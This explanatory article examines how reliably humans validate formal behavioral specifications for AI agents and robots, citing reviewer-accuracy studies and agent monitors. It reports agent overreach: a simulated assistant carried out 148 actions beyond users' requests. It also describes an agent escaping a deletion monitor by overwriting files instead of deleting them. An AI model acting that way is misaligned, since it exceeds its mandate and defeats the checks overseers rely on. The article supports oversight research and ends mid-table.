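# Whether human reviewers can reliably judge formal behavioral specifications for AI systems

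## What a formal behavioral specification says and what its reviewer must decide

A formal behavioral specification states what an AI system may, must and must not do, in a language precise enough for software to check the system's behavior against it. Roboticists write these specifications for the planners that control robots. More recently, developers have started writing them for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for example to query a database, make a payment or run a file command. Software cannot determine whether a specification matches what its author intended. A person has to judge that, and experiments since the 1990s have tested how well people do it.

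Suppose an agent manages a company's shared files. It can read, move and delete them, but the company wants it to delete a file only with a person's approval. A mistaken deletion may be impossible to undo, so the company would rather not rely on the model's judgment. An engineer sets out to write the rule formally, and a colleague has to review it.

### States, traces and operators

A state records which of the facts that a specification can mention are true at a given moment. For example, *delete* is true when the agent deletes a file, and *approve* is true when a person approves a deletion. A trace is one possible history of the system, written as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The designer chooses what counts as a step. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), each action by the agent is a step, but a tool's response is not.

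Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of traces. It has four basic operators, which Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, define along these lines:

- G p, "always": p holds now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or in some later state.
- X p, "next": p holds in the state after this one.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that.

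LTL is defined over infinite traces. A variant for finite traces suits an agent whose task finishes, but it changes some details, such as what "next" means in the last state.

"If p then q", written p → q, is a material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. So "if delete then approve" is true in any state without a deletion, whether or not there is an approval. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when its if-part never occurs.

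To refer to individual files or people, a specification needs quantifiers: "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "For every file the agent deletes, there exists a person who approved its deletion" uses both. Plain LTL has no quantifiers, but richer temporal logics do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical obligation that is nearly identical to the company's rule: for every object, an irreversible action on it needs prior approval for that same object.

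Robots also need deadlines and distances. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time limits to the operators and allows numerical conditions. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, built a grid game in which an agent has to reach an objective within 30 steps and never come within one space of its stationary opponents. With a single opponent, one could write this as

F[0,30] (distance to objective = 0) ∧ G[0,30] (distance to opponent > 1),

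where ∧ means "and". At some step from 0 to 30 the agent is at the objective, and at every step from 0 to 30 it is more than one space from the opponent.

### A formula that accepts the wrong traces

The company's requirement, in English, is "every deletion is approved". The engineer writes

G(delete → F approve).

The formula *G(delete → F approve)* looks right when read as "always, if there is a deletion, there is an approval", but it accepts traces in which a file is deleted before anyone approves. In one such trace, the agent deletes a file in s₀, a person approves in s₁, and nothing happens afterwards. Because *delete* is true in s₀, *F approve* must also be true there, and the approval in s₁ makes it true. There are no deletions from s₁ onward, so the conditional is vacuously true in each remaining state. It therefore holds in every state, and the formula accepts the trace.

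This specification is over-permissive, meaning that it allows some behavior nobody wanted, because F covers only the state in which the deletion happens and the states after it. For the same reason, the specification is also over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids some behavior the company wanted, though this is easier to miss. Suppose a person approves in s₀, the agent deletes in s₁, and no further approval follows. The formula rejects this trace because there is no approval in s₁ or later, even though this is exactly the procedure the company had in mind.

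Errors in formalizing requirements come partly from how people understand English. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, points out that listeners routinely infer an order of events that the speaker left unsaid. They take "she got on a horse and rode into the sunset" to mean that she got on the horse first, though "and" doesn't specify an order. A reader of "every deletion is approved" likewise assumes that the approval comes first, but in temporal logic the writer has to state that order explicitly.

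The engineer tries again with (¬delete) U approve, which means that no deletion happens until there is an approval (¬ means "not"). The order is now correct, but U also requires that an approval eventually happen, which rules out an agent that never deletes anything and never gets an approval. The engineer then writes a third version that allows for that case using ∨, which means "or".

| Trace | Wanted? | G(delete → F approve) | (¬delete) U approve | ((¬delete) U approve) ∨ G ¬delete |
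|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, then delete | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Delete, then approve | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Delete, never approve | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Neither ever happens | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The third version classifies all four traces correctly but is still wrong. If a person approves the deletion of an old draft and the agent then deletes the payroll records, the formula accepts this, because *approve* does not name a file and a single approval covers every later deletion. The rule has to begin "for every file f" and refer to deleting f and approving the deletion of f. Even then, it doesn't specify whether an approval lapses or whether a person can withdraw it. The company has to decide, because logic can't settle those questions.

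### What the reviewer has to judge

Studies of how well people "understand" specifications have measured at least three different things.

One task is to say what a formula means. Greenman and colleagues gave people formulas and asked for descriptions in English, which the researchers consider similar to deciding whether a specification is correct. The similarity is limited, because a reviewer could correctly describe the engineer's first formula as "Whenever the agent deletes a file, someone approves a deletion at that moment or later" and still mistakenly accept it.

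Another task is deciding whether a single trace satisfies a formula, which takes a state-by-state walk like the one above. All of Greenman and colleagues' groups did better at this than at describing formulas. At a research symposium on temporal logic, about 8% of the answers about traces were wrong, compared with 20% of the descriptions. Among students new to LTL, the figures were 27% and 48%. The groups were small, with 24 and 31 people, and people can get a yes-or-no question about a trace right by guessing, which they can't do with a written description. Still, a good score on traces is little evidence that someone can describe a formula correctly.

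The reviewer's job is validation, which means judging whether the specification captures what its author intended. That judgment covers every trace the specification allows. With just two facts, there are four possible states and 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible traces of ten steps, too many to check one at a time. The reviewer therefore has to reason about the formula as a whole or find a trace that shows the fault. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to give one losing path through the grid to call a specification invalid, or three winning paths to call it valid. A losing path that satisfies the specification proves it invalid, but as Hurley and colleagues acknowledge, three winning paths leave all the others unexamined.

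The reviewer also has to compare the formula with an intention that may exist only in people's heads. In the grid game, the researchers had decided beforehand that the intention was to win, but the file company hasn't finished deciding what it intends.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, but it cannot replace validation. Let B be the traces the system can produce, A the traces the specification allows, and W the traces people want. Verification establishes that B lies inside A. The company wants B to lie inside W, and this follows only if A also lies inside W, meaning the specification is not over-permissive. Checking B against A cannot establish this. For example, an agent that always deletes first and gets approval afterwards would pass verification against G(delete → F approve). A specification can also be over-restrictive, meaning that part of W falls outside A.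 Hurley and colleagues tested only for over-permissiveness. They counted a specification as valid if every path it allowed was a winning one, regardless of how many other winning paths it ruled out.

### Where such specifications are in use

In robot planning, software can construct behavior that satisfies a temporal formula. The formula then determines what the robot does instead of only testing the robot. Greenman and colleagues warn that if the formula is wrong, the software will follow it and build the wrong system.

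For AI agents, a monitor usually checks tool calls while the agent works. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built one called Agent-C (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025), which records the calls so far and blocks any new call that would break a rule. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, it raised conformance to policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

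For two of the rules in Kamath and colleagues' paper, a reviewer would have to judge whether the formal version matches the shop's policy. The policy requires the agent to first confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code. The formal rule lets the agent open an order only after a successful lookup by email. Taken alone, this rule is over-restrictive, because the agent could not open the order of a customer who gave only her name and zip code. The refund policy allows money to go back to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal condition checks for the original method or for the text "gift_card" in the payment given, but not whether the card exists or whose it is. They call this a faithful translation, and other parts of the software may well catch the difference, but the condition by itself is over-permissive. Agent-C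 guarantees that the agent follows the formal rule, even where the rule differs from the policy.

Similar systems soon followed. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces temporal policies on agent "skills" (packaged instructions for particular jobs), and *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives each tool action rules that permit, require or forbid it.

Specifications for AI-written code are often contracts, which are conditions that a program's output must meet for any permitted input. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A contract specifies which result is required, and software can check the code against it, but only the user can confirm that the contract matches their intent. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct programs and complete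 if it rejects incorrect ones, so an over-restrictive contract is unsound and an over-permissive one is incomplete.

Developers of these tools tend to divide the work the same way. In *GraphFlow* (2026), a system for automated workflows, AI may propose the contracts, software checks them mechanically, and humans remain responsible for validating the intent. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes the one remaining human duty as reviewing the statement that a proof establishes.

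### The case for relying on human review

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make the fullest argument for this division of labor in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Nobody then has to understand the AI system or read the proof, which a few hundred lines of human-written code can check.

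The part people do have to read is short by comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well. Their point is about world models, but it also applies to specifications. The rule "delete only what a person has approved" is far shorter than any agent able to manage a company's files. Regulators and outside critics can also dispute a written specification's assumptions in a way they cannot dispute the weights of a neural network. Once a specification exists, developers can hold new systems to it with much less effort.

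Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. "Harm" is vague, and a measurable proxy for it may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimizes for the proxy. They reply that most approaches to AI safety have to formalize their goals at some point, and that AI can help by criticizing drafts or finding cases on which two drafts differ. At one of the more ambitious levels on their scale of specifications, AI assembles the text from parts, all of which humans have audited.

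Dalrymple went on to direct a program along these lines at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program dropped its plan to fund specialized AI for the purpose because general models were improving faster than expected. It turned instead to tools for mathematical assurance and human oversight. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to audit carefully. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis treats auditing as an unsolved problem, whereas the 2024 paper mostly took the human audit for granted.

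The best example of this idea comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent programs checked the proof. Human experts had vetted the statement, which is a few lines long in Lean's shared library.

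A short statement can still mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, presents a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice this error. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. The deletion rule also relies on definitions outside the statement itself, though on a smaller scale. It is short because *approve* stands for software that decides who may approve and which message counts as a yes, and the reviewer has to trust or read that software too.

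Finding a proof of a theorem is evidence that the theorem was stated correctly, because a false statement has no proof. For the classification, Xena considers this by far the strongest evidence. Reviewers of behavioral rules lack this check, since a rule that is mistakenly too permissive makes the system more likely to pass. More therefore depends on people reading the rule correctly. Gordon suspects, from the mistakes experts make in writing LTL, that reviewing LTL is more error-prone than ordinary code review. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people judged specifications correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

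## How often reviewers judge a whole specification correctly

An accuracy of 65% doesn't tell a company how far it can rely on a reviewer. That also depends on which mistakes the reviewer makes, whether the reviewer notices when a judgment is shaky, and whether a colleague would catch what the reviewer missed. Four measures are useful here:

- Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. It needs a baseline, meaning the score someone could get without reading the specifications at all.
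- The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed specifications that the reviewer approves.
- Confidence should match correctness. If reviewers are surer when they are right, the company can send their doubtful cases to someone else.
- Agreement shows how far reviewers make the same mistakes, provided that someone already knows which specifications are flawed. Two people who approve everything agree perfectly.

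### How much one review achieves

Suppose the file company's engineers write 1,000 specifications and 20% of them are flawed. A reviewer accepts 60% of the flawed ones and 80% of the good ones. The reviewer therefore accepts 120 flawed and 640 good specifications, so about 16% of the accepted specifications (120 of 760) are flawed.

This reviewer is right 72% of the time. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 80% of the time, because 80% of the specifications are good. If accuracy were the only measure, the company should drop the review, even though it stops 80 flawed specifications. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. But when an agent can delete payroll records, wrongly accepting a specification is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the company may lose the records instead of just having to write another draft.

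The company could add a second reviewer and use only the specifications that both accept. The effect depends on whether the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Review | Flawed accepted (of 200) | Good accepted (of 800) | Flawed share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 120 | 640 | 16% |
| Two, independent errors | 72 | 512 | 12% |
| Two, identical errors | 120 | 640 | 16% |

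In general, if π is the flawed share before review, a the acceptance rate for flawed specifications and b the rate for good ones, the flawed share afterwards is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Each independent reviewer multiplies the ratio of flawed to good specifications by a/b, which is 0.75 here. The company would need twelve such reviewers to get the flawed share below 1%, and together they would reject 93% of the good specifications. Using a better reviewer, with a lower a/b, helps much more than adding mediocre ones.

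The 20% is an assumption, and the real figure will depend on who or what writes the specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports confirmed errors in 22 of 300 programming problems with formal specifications, or 7.3%, including faults in the accompanying programs. If 7.3% of the company's specifications were flawed, the same reviewer would reduce that to 5.6%.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Roboticists often describe temporal logic as something people can interpret. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched one large database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science to support the claim. None used the cited findings in its method, and none had anyone other than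 its authors interpret the specifications. One formula from this literature sets different conditions depending on whether a coordinate z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults. Most came from an MIT volunteer pool that includes the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal-methods research groups to find experts. Each participant judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a grid map with an STL specification for the blue team's plans in a game of capture the flag. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red opponents, which never move.

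Participants had three possible answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, and a decision tree. They were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Before the test, participants read explanations of the notation and did practice questions with feedback.

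Participants got an average of 13.6 of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. But it was slightly worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

The 45% understates how well participants could tell valid specifications from invalid ones, because those who recognized that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason got no credit. In a company, a reviewer who made that mistake would still have stopped the specification.

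Siu and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor affected the likelihood of a correct answer, holding the others fixed. Familiarity with formal methods, level of education, and whether the specification was valid all mattered. Age, format, and complexity, which they measured by the number of symbols and the depth of nesting, did not.

The English version didn't help participants, although they tended to prefer it, so their failures did not come mainly from forgetting what G and F mean. The result for complexity is weaker evidence because all the specifications were simple by the standards of real robots, and there was a slight trend toward more errors on the more complex ones.

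### The tendency to answer "valid"

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose. The difference between right and wrong answers was large in both cases. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.82 for valid specifications and −1.12 for those that allowed blue to lose. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

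Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to call a specification valid whether or not it is. They don't express it as a false acceptance rate, and their totals give only a rough idea of that rate. Participants scored 45% overall and more than 50% on the valid half of the specifications, so at least about 60% of their answers on the invalid half must have been wrong. Not all of these were false acceptances, because participants were also marked wrong for confusing the two kinds of invalid specification.

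One explanation is that people process negative information more slowly and would rather avoid the effort. Siu and colleagues also suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who did the same with the engineer's third version of the deletion rule might imagine an approval followed by a deletion, see that ((¬delete) U approve) ∨ G ¬delete accepts it, and sign off. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to keep looking until they reached a trace with one approval and two different files.

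If this explanation is right, part of the problem is how reviewers search, not how they read. A reviewer might understand every symbol and still decide whether blue can win when the task was to decide whether blue must win.

Siu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which students and researchers with LTL training judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. These participants did much better overall. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison but one, which involved traces that did not satisfy the formula. In another round with students, such traces again gave the less clear-cut result. This is loosely consistent with an affirmation bias among trained people, but the groups were small, so the missing significant difference may just reflect a lack of data. Checking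 one trace is also easier than judging all of them.

The bias did not appear in the 2024 follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, where a specification's validity made no significant difference to accuracy. The follow-up offered two answers instead of three and required some participants to produce an example path before answering, so it was not an exact replication of the earlier experiment.

### Would real reviewers do better?

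Most of the 62 participants were novices, and a company would be unlikely to let a novice approve the rules for an agent with access to its files. Only 13 had a familiarity rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for formal methods after Siu and colleagues lowered the ratings of people whose written explanations showed that they had misunderstood the term. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely among those familiar with them. Thirteen people are too few to establish how well experts do, but their results make it doubtful that knowing the notation is enough to judge a specification correctly.

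The task was also new to all participants, including the experts. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that people who work in formal methods rarely practice checking specifications by hand, and suggest that auditors, who look for ways around rules, might have more relevant training. A working reviewer would also have some idea of how often the specifications they review are wrong, though this might not help. Someone who has seen fifty good specifications in a row may approve the next one more readily.

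Participants also had little at stake. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score, and lost nothing by approving a losing specification. An engineer whose mistake could delete payroll records would presumably take more care. Siu and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation and decline to apply their percentages to real robots. The experiment is better evidence that people can fail badly at this task than of how often professionals do.

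The confidence results are harder to explain by inexperience. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and they were only very slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.09). The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Asking expert reviewers how sure they are may therefore not identify the specifications that need another look.

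### Programmers and AI-written assertions

The closest newer test, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), used people who do this kind of work. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions with English descriptions. For each function, a language model had written an assertion, which is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's output. The programmer had to decide whether each assertion was correct, and half of them were.

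The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their false acceptance rate was therefore 51%, about the same as chance. If 20% of specifications are flawed, the formula above gives 15% flawed among those accepted after one review, close to the invented reviewer's 16%. Programming experience and practice in writing assertions made no detectable difference.

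Programmers were again about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment that left out part of what the assertion required. Programmers who saw these comments were more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99), but no more accurate. Response times were more informative. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

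Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected any correct output of the function. Those assertions were too restrictive, whereas the losing specifications in the capture-the-flag game were too permissive. In both cases, people approved too readily. The programmers separately rated how completely each assertion covered the function's behavior, which is the judgment that matters for a rule that is too permissive. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs an assertion could catch.

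Kaufman and colleagues consider trust in AI and the greater effort of finding a fault as possible explanations for the 51%. Trust in AI can't be the whole explanation, since the capture-the-flag participants had no AI author to trust. People also approve too much when they supervise an agent directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people set standing rules for a simulated assistant, which carried out 148 actions beyond what they had requested, 133 of them with their approval.

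### Choosing among several versions

A company could instead show the reviewer several candidate specifications and ask which one is right. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* with access-control policies, which, like the deletion rule, state who may do what to which resource. One policy governed a gradebook used by faculty, students and teaching assistants. Fifty people with programming experience read each policy in English and looked for its match among formal candidates. One was correct, one permitted too much, one permitted too little, and one made both errors.

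Without further help, 40% of participants picked the correct version of one policy, and 46% did so for each of the other two. Guessing among the four candidates would be right 25% of the time. Prasad and colleagues kept the policies small because they expected larger ones to overwhelm people. Participants who chose wrongly tended to pick the candidate that permitted too much or the one that permitted too little, and seldom the one that made both errors.

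Prasad and colleagues also tested regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text. In one problem, about calendar dates, every candidate was wrong, and participants could answer that none was right. Of 50 people, 13 gave that answer, 5 were unsure, and 32 chose a wrong pattern, a false acceptance rate of 64%. Offering several versions makes the differences between them visible, but it may also lead reviewers to assume that one must be right.

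Few other recent papers test whether people can find a known fault. In *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a tool that writes specifications with a language model, 17 trained graduate students rated specifications from 1 to 5. None of the 25 earlier papers did as much, but high ratings show only that readers like a specification. If people tend to approve, they may like flawed ones too. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which readers would answer questions about five specifications and also see one with a deliberately wrong clause, to catch anyone answering from memory. The test had not been run when the paper appeared.

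### Whether a second reviewer catches the same faults

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether reviewers tend to miss the same flawed specifications. If each flawed specification gets past half of all reviewers, a second reviewer has an even chance of catching one that the first missed. If half of the flawed specifications get past every reviewer and the rest are always caught, the average miss rate is the same, but a second reviewer catches nothing new.

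Kaufman and colleagues give details for five of their functions, for which 10%, 18%, 60%, 75% and 82% of programmers recognized the incorrect assertion. The hardest assertion to judge was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. It looks right but fails when the first list contains a repeated element. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion holds only if it returns two. Nine in ten programmers approved this assertion, so a second reviewer would very probably have approved it too.

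On average, 51% of programmers wrongly approved each of these five assertions. If the rate had been the same for every assertion, two reviewers would both have approved a flawed one 26% of the time (0.51 squared). Because the rate varied, the figure is 35%. This probably overstates how much mistakes cluster on particular assertions, because Kaufman and colleagues picked three of the five functions for their extreme results, and each assertion in the study received only about 14 answers on average.

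The way reviewers work gives a reason to expect them to make some of their mistakes on the same specifications. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and many of them compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This method works well when a whole requirement is missing, but badly when every clause has a counterpart and one counterpart is subtly wrong. A second reviewer who uses the same method will have the same trouble.

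Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another reader. *AuXSpec* used both a review by one person and separate attempts to prove theorems about the specifications. The two methods overlapped on only 3 of the 14 problems with specification errors.

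## If-then rules

Rules for an agent are usually conditionals: if the agent does one thing, something else must be true. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people misread conditionals. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire tested whether people trained in logic and formal specification make the same mistakes.

With time left out, the deletion rule for a single file is "if the agent deletes, the file was approved". The formal rule is delete → approved, where *approved* is true once a person has approved the deletion.

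### What the conditional allows

Because → is the material conditional, only one combination of facts breaks the rule.

| delete | approved | delete → approved | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The agent deletes a file with approval |
| true | false | **false** | The agent deletes a file without approval |
| false | true | true | The agent keeps a file despite approval |
| false | false | true | The agent keeps a file without approval |

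People draw four kinds of inference from a conditional and one further fact. That fact affirms or denies either the if-part, called the antecedent, or the then-part, called the consequent (*Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, 2025).

| Inference | Further fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The agent deletes the file | The file has approval | Yes |
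| Modus tollens | The file has no approval | The agent does not delete it | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The agent does not delete the file | The file has no approval | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The file has approval | The agent deletes it | No |

Both fallacies lead to a false conclusion when a person approved the deletion but the agent kept the file. Someone who commits either fallacy is reading the rule backwards, as "if approved then delete".

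These mistakes can lead a reviewer to the wrong verdict. Suppose the company must also erase files when customers ask, so the agent must carry out every approved deletion. A reviewer who affirms the consequent will think that delete → approved already guarantees this, and will accept a rule that lets the agent ignore every request. A reviewer who misses the modus tollens may not notice that the rule stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files, because nobody approves those deletions.

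### An agent that never deletes

An agent that never deletes a file satisfies delete → approved in every state of every trace, because an if-then rule is vacuously true when its condition is false. The same agent also satisfies delete → ¬approved, which permits it to delete files only *without* approval. The two rules are therefore consistent, although they look contradictory.

Vacuous truth does no harm if the company only wants to prevent bad deletions, but it misleads a reviewer who takes a passed check as evidence that the approval step works. If none of the test traces contains a deletion, the agent passes without asking for approval. It can also pass this way if the monitoring software fails to recognize a deletion. For example, an agent might overwrite the payroll records with an empty file, which the monitor records as a write. *Delete* stays false, so the rule holds even though the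 records are gone. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for at least one trace in which the agent deletes a file and the monitor registers the deletion.

Many people would say that the rule doesn't apply to an agent that never deletes, rather than that it is "true" of that agent. The psychologist Peter Wason captured this intuition in what psychologists call a "defective" truth table, which gives a conditional no truth value when its if-part is false. The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, contrasts his analysis with the material conditional. Checking software has no third option besides satisfied and violated, and reports a rule that never applied as satisfied.

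### Choosing which logs to open

Wason also devised the best-known test of whether people know what would break a conditional, the selection task. A version for the file company would use four logs, each about a different file. Every log has one part recording what the agent did and another recording whether the file had approval, but the reviewer can see only one part of each:

- Log 1: the agent deleted the file.
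- Log 2: the agent kept the file.
- Log 3: the file had approval.
- Log 4: the file had no approval.

The reviewer has to open logs 1 and 4 to find out whether the agent kept to the rule, because log 1 might lack an approval and log 4 might contain a deletion. The file in log 3 had approval, so the rule holds there whatever the agent did, though a reviewer may be tempted to open that log too.

Wason used cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and an arbitrary rule connecting the two. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) gives the results of the early studies, which Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled in 1970. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combines 104 earlier and later experiments with abstract rules of this kind. Participants chose as follows, with each card described as the corresponding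 log.

| Logs chosen | Early studies | 104 abstract experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 46% | 39% |
| 1 only | 33% | 36% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 4% | 19% |
| Any other choice | 10% | Not counted |

The overall success rate is lower than 19%, because Ragni and colleagues calculated that figure only among people who made one of the four listed choices. In an experiment by Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), 20 of 351 participants (6%) chose the correct pair.

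A reviewer would probably do better with real logs than with a formula. Ragni and colleagues found that 64% of the counted choices were correct in 80 experiments where participants looked for people who might be violating a rule of conduct, such as a minimum drinking age. Checking logs for unapproved deletions is a similar task. Judging whether a formula permits unapproved deletions is less similar, because nobody has broken the rule yet and the reviewer has to imagine how an agent might.

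Many participants choose the two cards that the rule mentions. Psychologists call this matching bias, a tendency to treat something as relevant because it matches the words of the rule. Its effect depends on the rule's wording. For "if the agent deletes, the file is not protected", the logs that match the words are "deleted" and "protected", which are also the two that could reveal a violation. A reviewer who only matched words would choose correctly and appear to understand conditionals.

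According to Stahl and colleagues, the psychologist Jonathan Evans holds that people doing the selection task judge the relevance of each card separately, without reasoning about the rule. Ragni and colleagues tested whether people choose cards separately by simulating Stahl and colleagues' experiment 10,000 times. In the simulations, each card was as likely to be chosen as in the real experiment, but each choice was independent of the others. The combinations that real participants chose were more predictable than those in any of the simulations. The participants therefore did not judge each card separately, but they may still have preferred the cards that the rule names.

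Ragni and colleagues favor an older theory with three levels of insight. People with no insight choose only cards that the rule mentions. With partial insight, they consider every card and add any others that could confirm the rule or, if there are none, any that could refute it. With complete insight, they choose only cards that could refute it. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018), a summary of the final meta-analysis, reports that participants who got feedback over several rounds switched from choosing examples of the rule to choosing possible counterexamples. Most reviewers of specifications get no such feedback, and only learn that they approved a bad rule if something goes wrong.

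### Trained readers of Z

Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested whether errors of this kind persist despite training and formal notation. They used Z, a specification language based on set theory and predicate logic. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of a specification into English. Vinter and colleagues worried that a team's peer review could miss errors that everyone makes.

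Four larger studies followed the pilot, covering conditionals, "or", "and", and quantifiers, and all four included negation. The 120 participants were 72 university staff, 26 students and 22 professionals from software companies. All had some training in logical deduction and some knowledge of Z, with an average of 4.6 years' experience. Each study had 40 participants, so some people must have taken part in more than one.

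In each study, half of the participants saw abstract material about colors and shapes, and the rest saw realistic material, such as a library database or a missile guidance system. For each task, participants read a short description and some lines of Z, then chose one of four answers about what followed, including that nothing did. They worked unsupervised and without time pressure.

One realistic task concerned a nuclear reactor. In simplified notation, its rule was

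coolant temperature > maximum → ¬(status = OK).

The participant learned that the status was not OK and had to say what this implied about the temperature. It implies nothing, because the rule allows the status to be not OK for other reasons. Anyone who concluded that the coolant was too hot had affirmed the consequent.

The study of conditionals had 16 such tasks, one for each combination of the four inferences with an affirmative or negative if-part and an affirmative or negative then-part. Participants answered correctly 79% of the time with abstract material and 90% with realistic material. Realistic material did not help in all of the other studies, where the abstract group did better on many tasks.

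The paper contradicts itself about which inference was hardest. It first reports 73% correct for denying the antecedent, 83% for modus tollens, 85% for affirming the consequent and 98% for modus ponens, which would make denying the antecedent the hardest. It then describes affirming the consequent as the most difficult, with up to 45% of participants committing that fallacy, compared with up to 30% for denying the antecedent.

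The regression that Vinter and colleagues fitted to predict errors settles the matter. It measures how much easier each inference was than affirming the consequent, on a logarithmic scale of odds, and the value for denying the antecedent is positive (0.86). If the percentages in the sentence were right, it would have to be negative, at about −0.74. Suppose instead that 73% belongs to affirming the consequent. The regression then implies about 84% for modus tollens, 86% for denying the antecedent and 98% for modus ponens, which is very close to the other three published figures. The sentence almost certainly swaps the labels of the two fallacies, and the results should read:

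| Inference | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 98% |
| Denying the antecedent | 85% |
| Modus tollens | 83% |
| Affirming the consequent | 73% |

The trained participants almost always reasoned correctly from a rule's if-part to its then-part. They had more trouble with other inferences, and the most trouble working out what follows when the then-part is true.

Results also varied with polarity, meaning which parts of the rule were negative.

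| Form of the rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| p → ¬q | 88% |
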